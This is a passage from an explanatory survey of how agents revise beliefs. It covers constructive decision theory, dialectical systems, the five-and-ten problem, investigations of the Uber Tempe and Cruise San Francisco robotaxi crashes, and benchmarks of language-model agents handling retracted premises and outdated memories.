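A robot at a junction needs a good credence about one bridge, but the algorithm also has no way to concentrate on the sentences that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that another program could direct the computation and consult a logical inductor about which facts are related. They don't intend their algorithm for practical use.

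### Choices as programs

Logical induction gives an agent credences but no preferences. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, start from preferences and derive the rest. They observe that real choices, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", do not come with a list of states and outcomes, although Savage's theory needs both. In their theory, the agent chooses among simple programs made from basic actions and tests:

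**if** the map shows the bridge as open **then** cross **else** take the detour

A test is a yes-or-no question, and the agent can combine tests using "and" and "not". The agent's theory is the set of tests it takes to be certainly true. We construct the states by listing every combination of answers to the basic tests and deleting those that the theory rules out. For example, suppose a robot's basic tests are "the bridge is open", "the camera works" and "the camera shows a barrier", which have eight combinations of answers. If the robot's theory includes "a working camera shows a barrier exactly when the bridge is closed", two combinations are impossible, so the robot has six states instead of the eight it would have without this rule.

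The main axiom, called cancellation, concerns two equally long lists of programs. Suppose that in every state, the two lists lead to the same basic actions, each the same number of times. Then if every program but the last in the first list is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, the last program in the second list must be at least as good as its counterpart in the first. For example:

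| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | if open then cross else wait | if open then detour else wait |
| Program 2 | if open then detour else turn back | if open then cross else turn back |

In each list, one program has the robot cross and the other has it take the detour if the bridge is open. If the bridge is closed, one has it wait and the other has it return. If the robot likes program 1 in the first list at least as much as program 1 in the second, it must like program 2 in the second list at least as much as program 2 in the first. So its choice between crossing and taking the detour when the bridge is open can't depend on what it would do if the bridge were closed.

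Blume and colleagues proved that an agent's preferences satisfy a slightly stronger version of this axiom if and only if there are states, outcomes and a set V of pairs (u, p) of utility and probability functions such that program a is at least as good as program b exactly when

$$\sum_s u(a(s))\,p(s)\;\ge\;\sum_s u(b(s))\,p(s)\quad\text{for every }(u,p)\text{ in }V$$

If the agent can compare any two programs, one utility function and one probability function are enough. If it can't, V must contain several pairs of these functions, and the states may also have to describe the different ways the agent could complete its preferences.

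The theorem shows that an agent can maximize expected utility without being given states or outcomes. But the probabilities may be far from unique. If there is one test and the only actions are crossing and taking the detour, the robot has four essentially different programs. Suppose it likes always crossing best, then crossing only if the test is true, then crossing only if the test is false, and always taking the detour least. Any probability above 1/2 for the test fits this ranking, so the ranking doesn't determine whether the robot's credence is 0.51 or 0.99. Blume and colleagues also warn that the derived utilities are meaningful only if there is an independent reason to accept the outcomes that go with them.

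### Two descriptions of the same act

An agent may not know that two programs are equivalent. Blume and colleagues discuss a 1982 experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Eighteen percent chose radiation when they were told how many patients survived, and 44 percent chose it when the same data were presented as how many died.

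In constructive decision theory, "90 of 100 patients live" and "10 of 100 patients die" are separate tests. If the agent's theory includes their equivalence, the axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between programs that differ only in which description they use. If the theory doesn't include it, the agent may prefer one program to the other and still maximize expected utility, because its states include some in which the first description is true and the second is false.

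An agent may fail to notice that two tests are logically equivalent. Suppose one program sends the robot across if the map is current and the camera works, or if the operator confirms that the bridge is open. Another sends it across unless either the map is out of date and the operator hasn't confirmed, or the camera is faulty and the operator hasn't confirmed. These conditions are equivalent, but this is hard to see, so Blume and colleagues also allow states that assign "true" or "false" to each complex test separately, ignoring the usual rules for "and" and "not". They prove that their theorems still hold if the agent uses only finitely many tests. When the robot works out that two tests are equivalent, it could delete the states in which their answers differ, much as it deletes Hacking's personal possibilities.

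This describes a confused decision-maker convincingly, but it is a weak standard for a good one. An agent that strictly prefers one of two equivalent programs would pay a small fee to exchange the other for it, and would gain nothing. The axiom does not require the agent to look for the equivalence first. With enough unrecognized equivalences, almost any apparently inconsistent set of choices would satisfy the axiom.

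### Dialectical systems

An agent that accepts propositions outright can also discover their consequences gradually. AGM revision assumes that the agent can tell at once whether new information contradicts its beliefs, but in a sufficiently rich language no program can always tell. The agent will eventually derive a contradiction if there is one, but it may search forever without confirming that there is none.

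Roberto Magari introduced dialectical systems in the 1970s to model how mathematicians work by trial and error. *Comparing Dialectical Systems* (Andrews and San Mauro, 2025) describes three versions. Each starts with a list of assumptions in order of priority and derives more of their consequences at every stage. It adds the next assumption as long as it finds no problem. When it finds one, it looks for the shortest opening part of the list that produces the problem and removes every assumption after that part. It then changes the last assumption in the part, rejecting it if the problem is a contradiction or replacing it if the problem is a counterexample. For instance, 2 is a counterexample to "all prime numbers are odd", so the system might replace that assumption with "all prime numbers greater than 2 are odd".

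Suppose the map shows the bridge as open and the camera shows it as closed, but the robot needs several steps of reasoning to notice the conflict:

| Stage | The map is current | The camera works | The detour is dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accepted | not yet considered | not yet considered |
| 2 | accepted | accepted | not yet considered |
| 3 | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| 4 | accepted | rejected | removed |
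| 5 | accepted | rejected | accepted |

The robot finds the contradiction after stage 3. It rejects the assumption that the camera is reliable because that assumption has lower priority than the map's reliability. It also briefly loses its belief about the detour, which had nothing to do with the conflict. A truth maintenance system would have avoided this loss by recording which assumptions the contradiction depended on. If the robot had found a counterexample instead, such as one wrong image taken at night, it could have replaced "the camera works" with "the camera works in daylight".

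Rejection isn't always final. If the robot later finds that "the map is current" leads to a contradiction by itself, it goes back to the start of the list and reconsiders the camera.

The system's final beliefs are the assumptions that it accepts from some stage onward. If every position on the list eventually settles, these beliefs include all their own consequences. Earlier work had shown that replacing assumptions is more powerful than only rejecting them. Andrews and San Mauro proved that a system that can do both can reach some final sets of beliefs that no system limited to replacement can. So rejection adds to what replacement can do, at least when the agent has unlimited time.

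The more important result for a robot is that no general method can determine whether every position will settle. Even if they all do, the robot gets no signal that a particular belief is final. If it has to act at stage 3, it does so while holding two assumptions that imply opposite conclusions about the bridge, and it hasn't detected the conflict. As in AGM revision, someone also has to rank the map and the camera.

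### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons about its own program can make a bad choice without believing anything false. Suppose it can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Its program checks a list of claims about what it would get from each and acts on the first claim it can prove. The first claim on the list happens to be "if the agent takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0". The agent can reason as follows:

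1. Suppose the agent can prove the claim. Then its program makes it take the five.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of the claim is true.
3. It doesn't take the ten. In classical logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if the claim is provable, it is true.

The logician Martin Löb proved that if a system such as ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this claim is provable, it is true", it can prove the claim itself. So an agent that knows its own program and searches long enough proves the claim and takes the five. The claim is true only because the agent never takes the ten, so it is useless for predicting what would happen if the agent did.

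Using probabilities doesn't automatically solve the problem. If the agent is certain that it will take the five, its expected payoff given that it takes the ten is undefined, because calculating it means dividing zero by zero. The same thing happened when the robot learned of a camera fault it had given probability zero, but here the event with probability zero is one of the agent's own options.

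Garrabrant and colleagues discuss the wider difficulty of reasoning about what would follow if something false were true. In 1993, a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of an unusual kind. Once the theorem was proved, classical logic allowed any conclusion to follow from its being false. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein argued in 2015 that a deterministic agent faces this difficulty whenever it compares its options, because all but one are options its program will not take.

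One proposed repair is a rule that the agent must immediately take any action it proves it won't take. In the example, anyone who takes the ten gets $10, so the bad claim implies that the agent won't take it. If the agent could prove the claim, it could soon prove that it won't take the ten, and the new rule would make it do so. Its axioms would then have led to a contradiction. So if the axioms are consistent and the agent checks the new rule thoroughly enough, it can't prove the bad claim. But the rule is dangerous if the agent is given a false or careless axiom. For example, if an engineer added the axiom "the robot never drives into the river", the rule would make the robot drive into the river.

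Another repair is to have the agent choose at random occasionally, perhaps once in a thousand decisions. Every action then has a positive probability, and an agent that faces the same choice often enough will learn that taking the ten pays $10. This is acceptable when a bad choice loses a few dollars, but not when it could put a robot in a river. Random choices can also mislead the agent. If the operator opens the bridge only for robots that announce a crossing in advance, a robot that crosses only at random will always find it closed and wrongly conclude that crossing never works.

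A logical inductor may also help, because it usually has to give a false sentence a non-negligible probability until the theorem prover refutes it. If the agent decides before then, its credences about the actions it won't take may be reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues think this is plausible but haven't proved it. The probability of a refuted sentence goes to zero in the limit, and their guarantees don't cover credences conditional on such a sentence.

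An agent can also have no beliefs about its own choice, as in Savage's theory, so the robot never needs the probability that it will cross. This works well for an ordinary bridge, which is open or closed whatever the robot's program does, but it fails if the operator predicts the robot's choice by running a copy of its program. The state of the bridge then depends on the same calculation as the choice.

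## Automated-vehicle crashes in Tempe and San Francisco

An automated vehicle revises its beliefs many times a second. It has to work out what each nearby object is, where it is going and whether to brake, often from incomplete or conflicting sensor data. This process went wrong in two well-documented crashes. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian after its software repeatedly discarded the record of her movements. In October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, mistook the collision for a side impact and dragged her while pulling over.

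### The last six seconds in Tempe

The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue at night, where there was no crosswalk. The test vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV with a human operator in the driver's seat, was approaching at about 44 mph. The fullest account is the National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

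The SUV carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software used their data to classify each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted the object's path:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the left lane, next to the SUV |
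| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the SUV's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her on the right, but by 1.2 seconds there was no longer room, and it detected an emergency.

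The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. However, the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. The SUV traveled about 60 feet in that second.

When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software still predicted a collision. It could not prevent one within Uber's braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. So it sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

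The delay is defensible if false alarms are common. The software's response after the delay is much harder to defend, because by then it had checked the hazard and still predicted a collision. A slower impact is less dangerous than a faster one, so the response was a failure of belief-action consistency that Uber had designed into the system.

### What reclassification erased

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (where it had been) and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that when an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history to predict its path. Objects classified as "other" had no goal either, so the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the SUV's path.

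The pedestrian entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact and was partly in the SUV's lane 2.4 seconds later. Her successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, but the software stopped using her earlier positions each time it changed her label, and a single position doesn't show whether something is moving.

In terms of the four senses of consistency, this was a failure of support consistency, because the software dropped a conclusion whose grounds had survived. The relevant beliefs had different grounds:

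| Belief | Grounds | Correct response to a new class |
|---|---|---|
| The object was at these positions | Sensor readings | Keep |
| The object is moving across the road | Its successive positions | Keep |
| The object will follow the lane | It is a vehicle | Withdraw or reconsider |

A truth maintenance system that recorded these grounds would have reconsidered only the last belief. Uber's software also lost the second belief, although nothing had refuted it.

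Discarding an object's tracking history is sometimes right. If a tracker switches by mistake from a parked car to a cyclist coming out from behind it, the car's earlier positions can't be used to estimate the cyclist's speed. But a sudden jump in position would be better evidence of such a switch than a new label.

Keeping the history might not have been enough. When a label lasted for more than a moment, as at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software used the history it had accumulated since the last change, but still predicted that she would travel along the left lane because that was the usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle there. These histories were only 0.3 and 0.1 seconds long, so they are a poor test of what a complete one would have done. The software also did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict such a crossing from a person's speed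 and direction, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

An alternative is a tracker that keeps one history for each object and a probability for each class. New evidence about the class then changes the probabilities and leaves the history alone. The following figures are invented, but they show how this would work for an object moving sideways at walking pace:

| | Vehicle | Bicycle | Pedestrian |
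|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the class, from shape alone | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability of such movement, given the class | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the class, given the movement | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Probability of entering the SUV's lane, given the class and the movement | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The third row comes from conditionalizing on the movement. Weighting the last row by the third gives a probability of about 0.71 that the object will enter the SUV's lane. So the history helps both to classify the object and to predict its path. Even with the class probabilities in the first row, this probability would be about 0.3, which is a good reason to slow down. But this kind of tracker would also fail if its designers had assumed that nobody crosses outside a crosswalk.

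After the crash, Uber changed its software to use all of an object's previous positions even when its class changes, and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. Uber then simulated the crash with a newer version, which classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This suggests that the crash was preventable, but the new version included other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much difference keeping the earlier positions made.

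### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She failed to monitor them because her cell phone, which was streaming a television show, distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down toward it for 34 percent of the time the SUV was moving on public roads, including five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and respond in time to prevent the crash.

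The Board also found that Uber contributed to the crash by having inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervising its operators poorly, and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it cited were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and weak oversight by Arizona's transportation department.

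Several of Uber's decisions had removed protections against a software error. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the operators in each vehicle from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. It also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

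A pedestrian crossing there was also foreseeable. Uber's vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and Uber's training prepared operators for people crossing outside crosswalks. The software's designers could therefore have accounted for such a pedestrian without a special theory for handling surprises.

### What the Cruise vehicle inferred

On the night of October 2, 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco entered a crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the Cruise vehicle's lane, then stopped in the next one because of oncoming traffic. A human-driven Nissan hit her there and threw her into the Cruise vehicle's path. The Cruise vehicle hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel, and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it began to move again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

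The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise, which released a redacted version of the findings (Cruise, 2024). The vehicle's software had inferred a side impact, so it tried to pull over to the outermost lane when it should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. The vehicle was already in the outermost lane, but the map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software concluded that it had to keep going.

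The mistake about the impact came from poor information about the pedestrian's position. According to Exponent, quoted in The Autopian, the lidar sensors used for tracking could detect only her raised leg, bent toward the next lane, just before the collision. The software therefore placed her at the side of the vehicle when she was in front of it.

The vehicle also had information that pointed the other way. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the published timelines, which include the following:

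| Seconds from impact | Information available to the vehicle |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A camera recorded the Nissan hitting the pedestrian in the next lane. |
| −2.0 to −0.3 | The software lost track of her, then classified her as a pedestrian from time to time. |
| −0.25 | The software braked because something was occupying the road directly ahead. |
| 0 to 8.8 | Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side. |
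| 3.8 | The left front wheel spun because her body was resisting the vehicle's movement. |
| 5.8 | The rotation of the left rear wheel no longer matched that of the others, and the vehicle began to stop. |

The software briefly detected her legs after the impact but did not classify or track them. The wheel data came too late to prevent the pullover, but the earlier information was available before the vehicle moved again. Koopman, a safety engineer, thinks this earlier information should at least have made the vehicle wait for approval from Cruise's remote staff.

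The San Francisco failure differed from the Tempe failure in that the error was about where the pedestrian was. Exponent concluded that her changing classification did not contribute to the pullover, because after a collision the software treats every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. Koopman nevertheless describes the vehicle as having in effect forgotten her, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that it forgot it had just run over a presumed pedestrian. These views are compatible, because a better label would not have changed the response, but a lasting record that a person had just been hit nearby and had not been located since would have been a reason to doubt that the collision was a side impact.

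Pulling over was the action the software was supposed to take given what it had inferred, so its action was consistent with its beliefs. But it acted on one explanation of the collision without testing it against the rest of the evidence. Livingstone, the spacecraft diagnosis program, would have treated a mismatch between the wheels as a conflict and looked for an explanation that fit. The Cruise vehicle instead followed a general rule to stop when it could no longer move accurately. It never identified the cause of the mismatch, but the rule limited the harm, since the vehicle might otherwise have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet.

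The difference in possible harm was also a reason to stay put. Suppose that dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. Under the expected-utility rule from the bridge example, the vehicle should then move only if the probability that nobody is underneath exceeds 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 percent. Remote staff connected to the vehicle within five seconds of the impact, so a short wait could have given it better information while doing little harm.

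The sources agree less about the first impact. Exponent concluded that it may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. But Exponent also calculated that the vehicle could have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had started braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The vehicle sent the braking command about half a second after she landed. Koopman adds that the vehicle could have slowed down earlier, since it had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan on paths that might cross. Its software checked whether either would get in the vehicle's way, but not whether they would hit each other. Koopman also recommends assuming that the published reports present the events as favorably to Cruise as possible.

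### What changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash and resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It put a second operator back in each vehicle, monitored the operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. Uber told the Board that false alarms had not increased as a result, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph.

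The Board also made recommendations to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. One of them, listed in a letter from NHTSA (2020), would require companies testing automated driving systems to submit assessments of their own safety. At the time of the Tempe crash, federal policy only invited companies to submit them.

In San Francisco, Cruise's handling of the aftermath led to tougher action. On October 24, 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because it said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at their first meeting. According to Cruise, the law firm it hired found no proof of intent to mislead regulators, but blamed poor leadership and a failure to point out what had happened. The chief executive and several other senior staff left.

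In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It also states that the vehicle would have stayed where it was after hitting the pedestrian if it had been running the updated software. The update changed how the software detects and responds to collisions, which addresses the pullover but not the earlier loss of tracking. NHTSA closed the federal investigation in January 2025 on the grounds that Cruise had recalled the software and no longer had vehicles on public roads (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

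Two federal agencies, NHTSA and NTSB, have since begun separate investigations into a collision between a student pedestrian and a vehicle operated by Waymo, another robotaxi company. NHTSA opened its evaluation in January 2026. NTSB has not yet announced a probable cause, so it is too early to attribute the crash to a failure of perception or tracking.

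## Language-model agents whose information changes

A language model is a program trained to continue text. A language-model agent uses one to choose actions, such as searching a file or booking a hotel, and often keeps notes between conversations. Statements that no longer apply often stay in the text the model works from. This is the opposite of the problem in Tempe, where Uber's software stopped using the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

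### Why a language model has no belief set

A language model computes each answer from its context, which is the text it receives: instructions, the conversation so far and any notes the agent has looked up. It also draws on what it learned in training. Neither source contains a list of accepted propositions with reasons for them. Suppose the delivery robot uses a language model as its planner, and the context contains three statements:

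1. The camera shows a barrier.
2. So the bridge is closed.
3. Disregard the camera, because it is faulty.

In Doyle's truth maintenance system, the news of the fault would remove "the bridge is closed" unless something else supported it. For a language model, the news is just more text, and the first two statements are still in the context and can still affect the next answer. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) explains that a symbolic program leaves out a withdrawn premise and recomputes what follows from the rest, but nothing guarantees that a language model will reassess anything. For a language model, contraction (giving up a belief without accepting its negation) is only an instruction, which it may not follow.

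The model can therefore violate support consistency in two opposite ways. It may keep treating the bridge as closed after losing its only reason to, or it may drop that conclusion when a road notice still supports it.

### Withdrawing a reason but not the conclusion

An earlier benchmark, Belief-R (2024), tested whether models revise or keep a conclusion when they receive a new premise. Park and colleagues withdrew a premise instead. In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority, so the model answers B. The user then withdraws B's priority and repeats the question. The correct answer is still B, because B also has the highest score. In other cases someone else has the highest score, so the answer should change.

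Park and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These were small to medium-sized models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo families. The table gives their average accuracy in percent, with the results for short step-by-step reasoning in parentheses:

| Task | First answer | After withdrawal, answer should stay the same | After withdrawal, answer should change |
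|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100 | 46.7 (74.5) | 93.1 (91.8) |
| Tracking a changing situation (bAbI) | 76.1 | 64.5 (79.8) | 56.4 (80.1) |
| Logical inference (FOLIO) | 63.1 | 30.9 (53.5) | 81.3 (80.9) |
| Logical inference (ProofWriter) | 52.7 | 28.6 (41.2) | 42.3 (58.4) |

The figure of 93.1 percent does not by itself show successful revision, because a crude rule would score even higher. A model that always rejected the candidate that had lost priority and picked the best of the others would get every changed answer right and every unchanged answer wrong. This is like taking "disregard the camera" to mean "the bridge is open". Qwen3-14B came close to this pattern, with 100 percent of changed answers and 17.1 percent of unchanged answers correct. Some of the models' written reasoning also fits the pattern, because it compares only the two other candidates.

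The models differed a lot. Llama-3.1-8B kept the right candidate in 91.1 percent of cases, but on the FOLIO problems it kept the right answer in only 16.4 percent.

Step-by-step reasoning helped on every task. The models used it only for their second answer, and on bAbI that answer was then more accurate than the first. Some of the gain must therefore come from reasoning in general rather than from better handling of the withdrawal.

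Instructions helped much less. With five of the models, Park and colleagues added an instruction to review the remaining evidence. This raised accuracy on answers that should stay the same by an average of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a general instruction to be accurate.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) had a much larger effect. It raised accuracy on answers that should stay the same by 32 to 53 points, depending on the task, and Qwen3-14B went from 17.1 to 99.8 percent on the candidate task. But models trained only on the candidate task improved by 2 to 6 points on the other three, and Llama-3.1-8B got worse on FOLIO. The models may have learned the pattern of each task rather than a general habit of checking what evidence is left. When evidence has a fixed format, a few lines of ordinary code could instead delete the withdrawn statement and compare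 the scores without error.

### Memories that go out of date

Often nobody tells an agent that an earlier statement is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The two statements don't contradict each other, but the assistant should no longer assume that the user is cycling to work.

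STALE, published in May 2026, is a benchmark of 400 such scenarios, set in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In some scenarios both statements concern the same fact. For instance, a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, a change in one fact affects another, as with the leg and the bicycle. The benchmark asks three kinds of question about each scenario:

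- **Recognition:** Does the user still cycle to work?
- **False premise:** Since the user cycles every day, can you write a bicycle maintenance plan?
- **Adaptation:** Can you suggest a plan for getting to work this week?

In the table, the first figure in each pair is for changes to the same fact and the second is for knock-on effects. All figures are percentages.

| System | Recognition | False premise | Adaptation | Overall |
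|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model without an added memory program. When the remembered fact itself had changed, it recognized the outdated memory 92 percent of the time but adapted its advice only 71 percent of the time. The gap was wider for Qwen3.5-27B, at 76 and 39 percent. Chao and colleagues conclude that recognizing an outdated memory doesn't ensure that a model will act on the new information.

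Chao and colleagues asked each question separately, so a model that recognized the change when asked about it may never have considered it when planning a commute. That could explain the apparent failure of belief-action consistency. They also examined attention, a measure of which parts of the text a model draws on, in two Qwen models and found little sign that the models connected the new statement with the old one before a question prompted them to. On this reading, the model resembles the robot that has both log entries about the faulty cameras but hasn't combined them.

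The false-premise questions are harder to interpret. A user who asks for a maintenance plan because they cycle every day has given newer evidence that they cycle. An agent that followed the AGM theory's Success postulate would accept it. The best response is probably to mention the broken leg and ask whether the user is still cycling, but accepting the premise is a less obvious mistake than recommending a bicycle to someone with a broken leg.

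Adding a memory program did not reliably help. Chao and colleagues tested five existing programs with GPT-4o-mini, and four scored below the 8.7 percent the model achieved alone. The best, LightMem, scored 17.8 percent. It usually found the new information, but even when it did, it failed on 78.6 percent of the adaptation questions. The problem began when LightMem stored the new statement. It often retrieved the old statement at that point, but classified only 3.3 percent of these old entries as needing an update.

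### Marking memories as stale

Chao and colleagues therefore built a prototype, CUPMem, that decides which memories are still valid before anyone asks about them. When a conversation ends, it works as follows:

1. It extracts statements that may change what it has stored about the user.
2. It looks for older memories that these statements could affect, including memories on other subjects. A broken leg leads it to check the user's exercise and travel habits.
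3. A language model decides whether to keep each of these memories, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the current situation as unknown.
4. When a question arrives, the program treats only active memories as current. If the question assumes something stale, CUPMem blocks the assumption.

With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. On the adaptation questions, it reached only 32 and 43 percent, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without CUPMem. CUPMem's higher overall score depends on the false-premise questions, since Gemini averages about 72 percent on the other two kinds and CUPMem about 64.

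The "active" and "stale" marks resemble the "in" and "out" labels of Doyle's system, and "unknown" matches the case where both a sentence and its negation are out. To find what to reconsider, Doyle's system follows the reasons it recorded for each inference, whereas CUPMem uses a language model to judge which memories a new fact affects. This lets CUPMem work with ordinary conversation, where nobody has recorded any reasons, but the model can miss a connection. If the leg healed, Doyle's system would restore the cycling belief once the injury was labeled "out", but CUPMem would need another judgment from the model to restore it.

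In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that leaves a team and later returns. While it is away, four other agents may change the hotel or train in its travel plan. If the returning agent restores all its old notes, it may act on an outdated booking, but if it discards them, it loses the parts of the plan that still hold.

The TRACE program combines the old notes with the updates made since the agent left. It removes anything that an update explicitly replaces, then looks for updates that might undermine a remaining note without mentioning it. A second check tests each suspected connection. TRACE also checks each note's source, date and relevance, and whether the agent has permission to use it. If the surviving notes don't cover the agent's unfinished tasks, TRACE blocks or resets the agent's return.

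In one test, the old notes were still valid in half the cases and stale in the other half. With all three models tested, TRACE made at least 92.6 percent of the valid information available and rejected at least 98.4 percent of the stale information. Restoring everything failed whenever the notes were stale, and discarding everything lost all the valid notes. However, with a Qwen model, agents that discarded everything gave slightly more correct answers than agents using TRACE (96.4 percent compared with 94.3), so the answers evidently didn't depend much on the old notes.

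Xiong and colleagues also adapted the STALE scenarios with knock-on effects:

| Model | Best of five simpler methods | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.0% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.9% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3% | 88.8% |

These results show that language models can score above 55.2 percent on such scenarios. Even without TRACE, Gemini 3 Flash did much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro had in the original test, where Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46 percent on knock-on effects. But Xiong and colleagues had changed the set-up, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model is better.

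In a smaller test with Qwen, CUPMem scored 80.6 percent overall and 75 percent on adaptation, compared with 58.9 and 60 percent for TRACE, so GPT-4o-mini may partly explain CUPMem's weak adaptation results in the original study. CUPMem processed about 2 million tokens per episode, compared with 500,000 for TRACE and about 217,000 for the simpler methods. On a different benchmark, where updates explicitly replaced old information, TRACE had no consistent advantage, so its extra token use is hard to justify there.

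### Old and new versions side by side

A simpler kind of change occurs when an agent's notes contain several versions of one fact, such as the cyclist Peter Sagan's old and new teams. If the agent is asked which team Sagan rides for now, a similarity search has no basis for ranking the new version higher, since both mention Sagan and a team. Murshed (2026) tested this in *StaleBench* with 892 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as people's employers and the owners of companies. An ordinary similarity search put an outdated version first 53 percent of the time.

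Sorting the top results by date seems an easy solution, and it nearly doubled how often the current version came first. But an agent usually gives a language model several results to read, so Murshed also measured the accuracy of the model's final answer. The last two columns show what happened when each statement came with its year:

| How the program handles versions | Current version first | Qwen2.5-14B, no dates | GLM-4.6, no dates | Qwen2.5-14B, with dates | GLM-4.6, with dates |
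|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 46.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Similarity, then sort by date | 92.5% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Identify the subject, keep old versions | 98.9% | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Identify the subject, delete old versions | 98.9% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

The last two methods returned the same first result for all 468 test questions and differed only in the other results, yet Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy differed by 65.6 points between them. Like the robot with reports of both "open" and "closed", the model had contradictory statements and no indication of which to trust. Sorting the statements by date lowered Qwen's accuracy by 22.9 points, but when Murshed reversed their order, sorting raised it by 13.9 points.

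Deleting old versions and showing dates both solved the problem. Showing dates seems better when they are reliable, because the agent can still go back to an older report if the latest one is wrong. Deletion makes more sense when storage is limited or the dates can't be trusted, but it requires the program to recognize that two statements describe the same fact. When later statements used short forms of names, the score of one method that relied on exact names fell from 97.2 to 16.9 percent.

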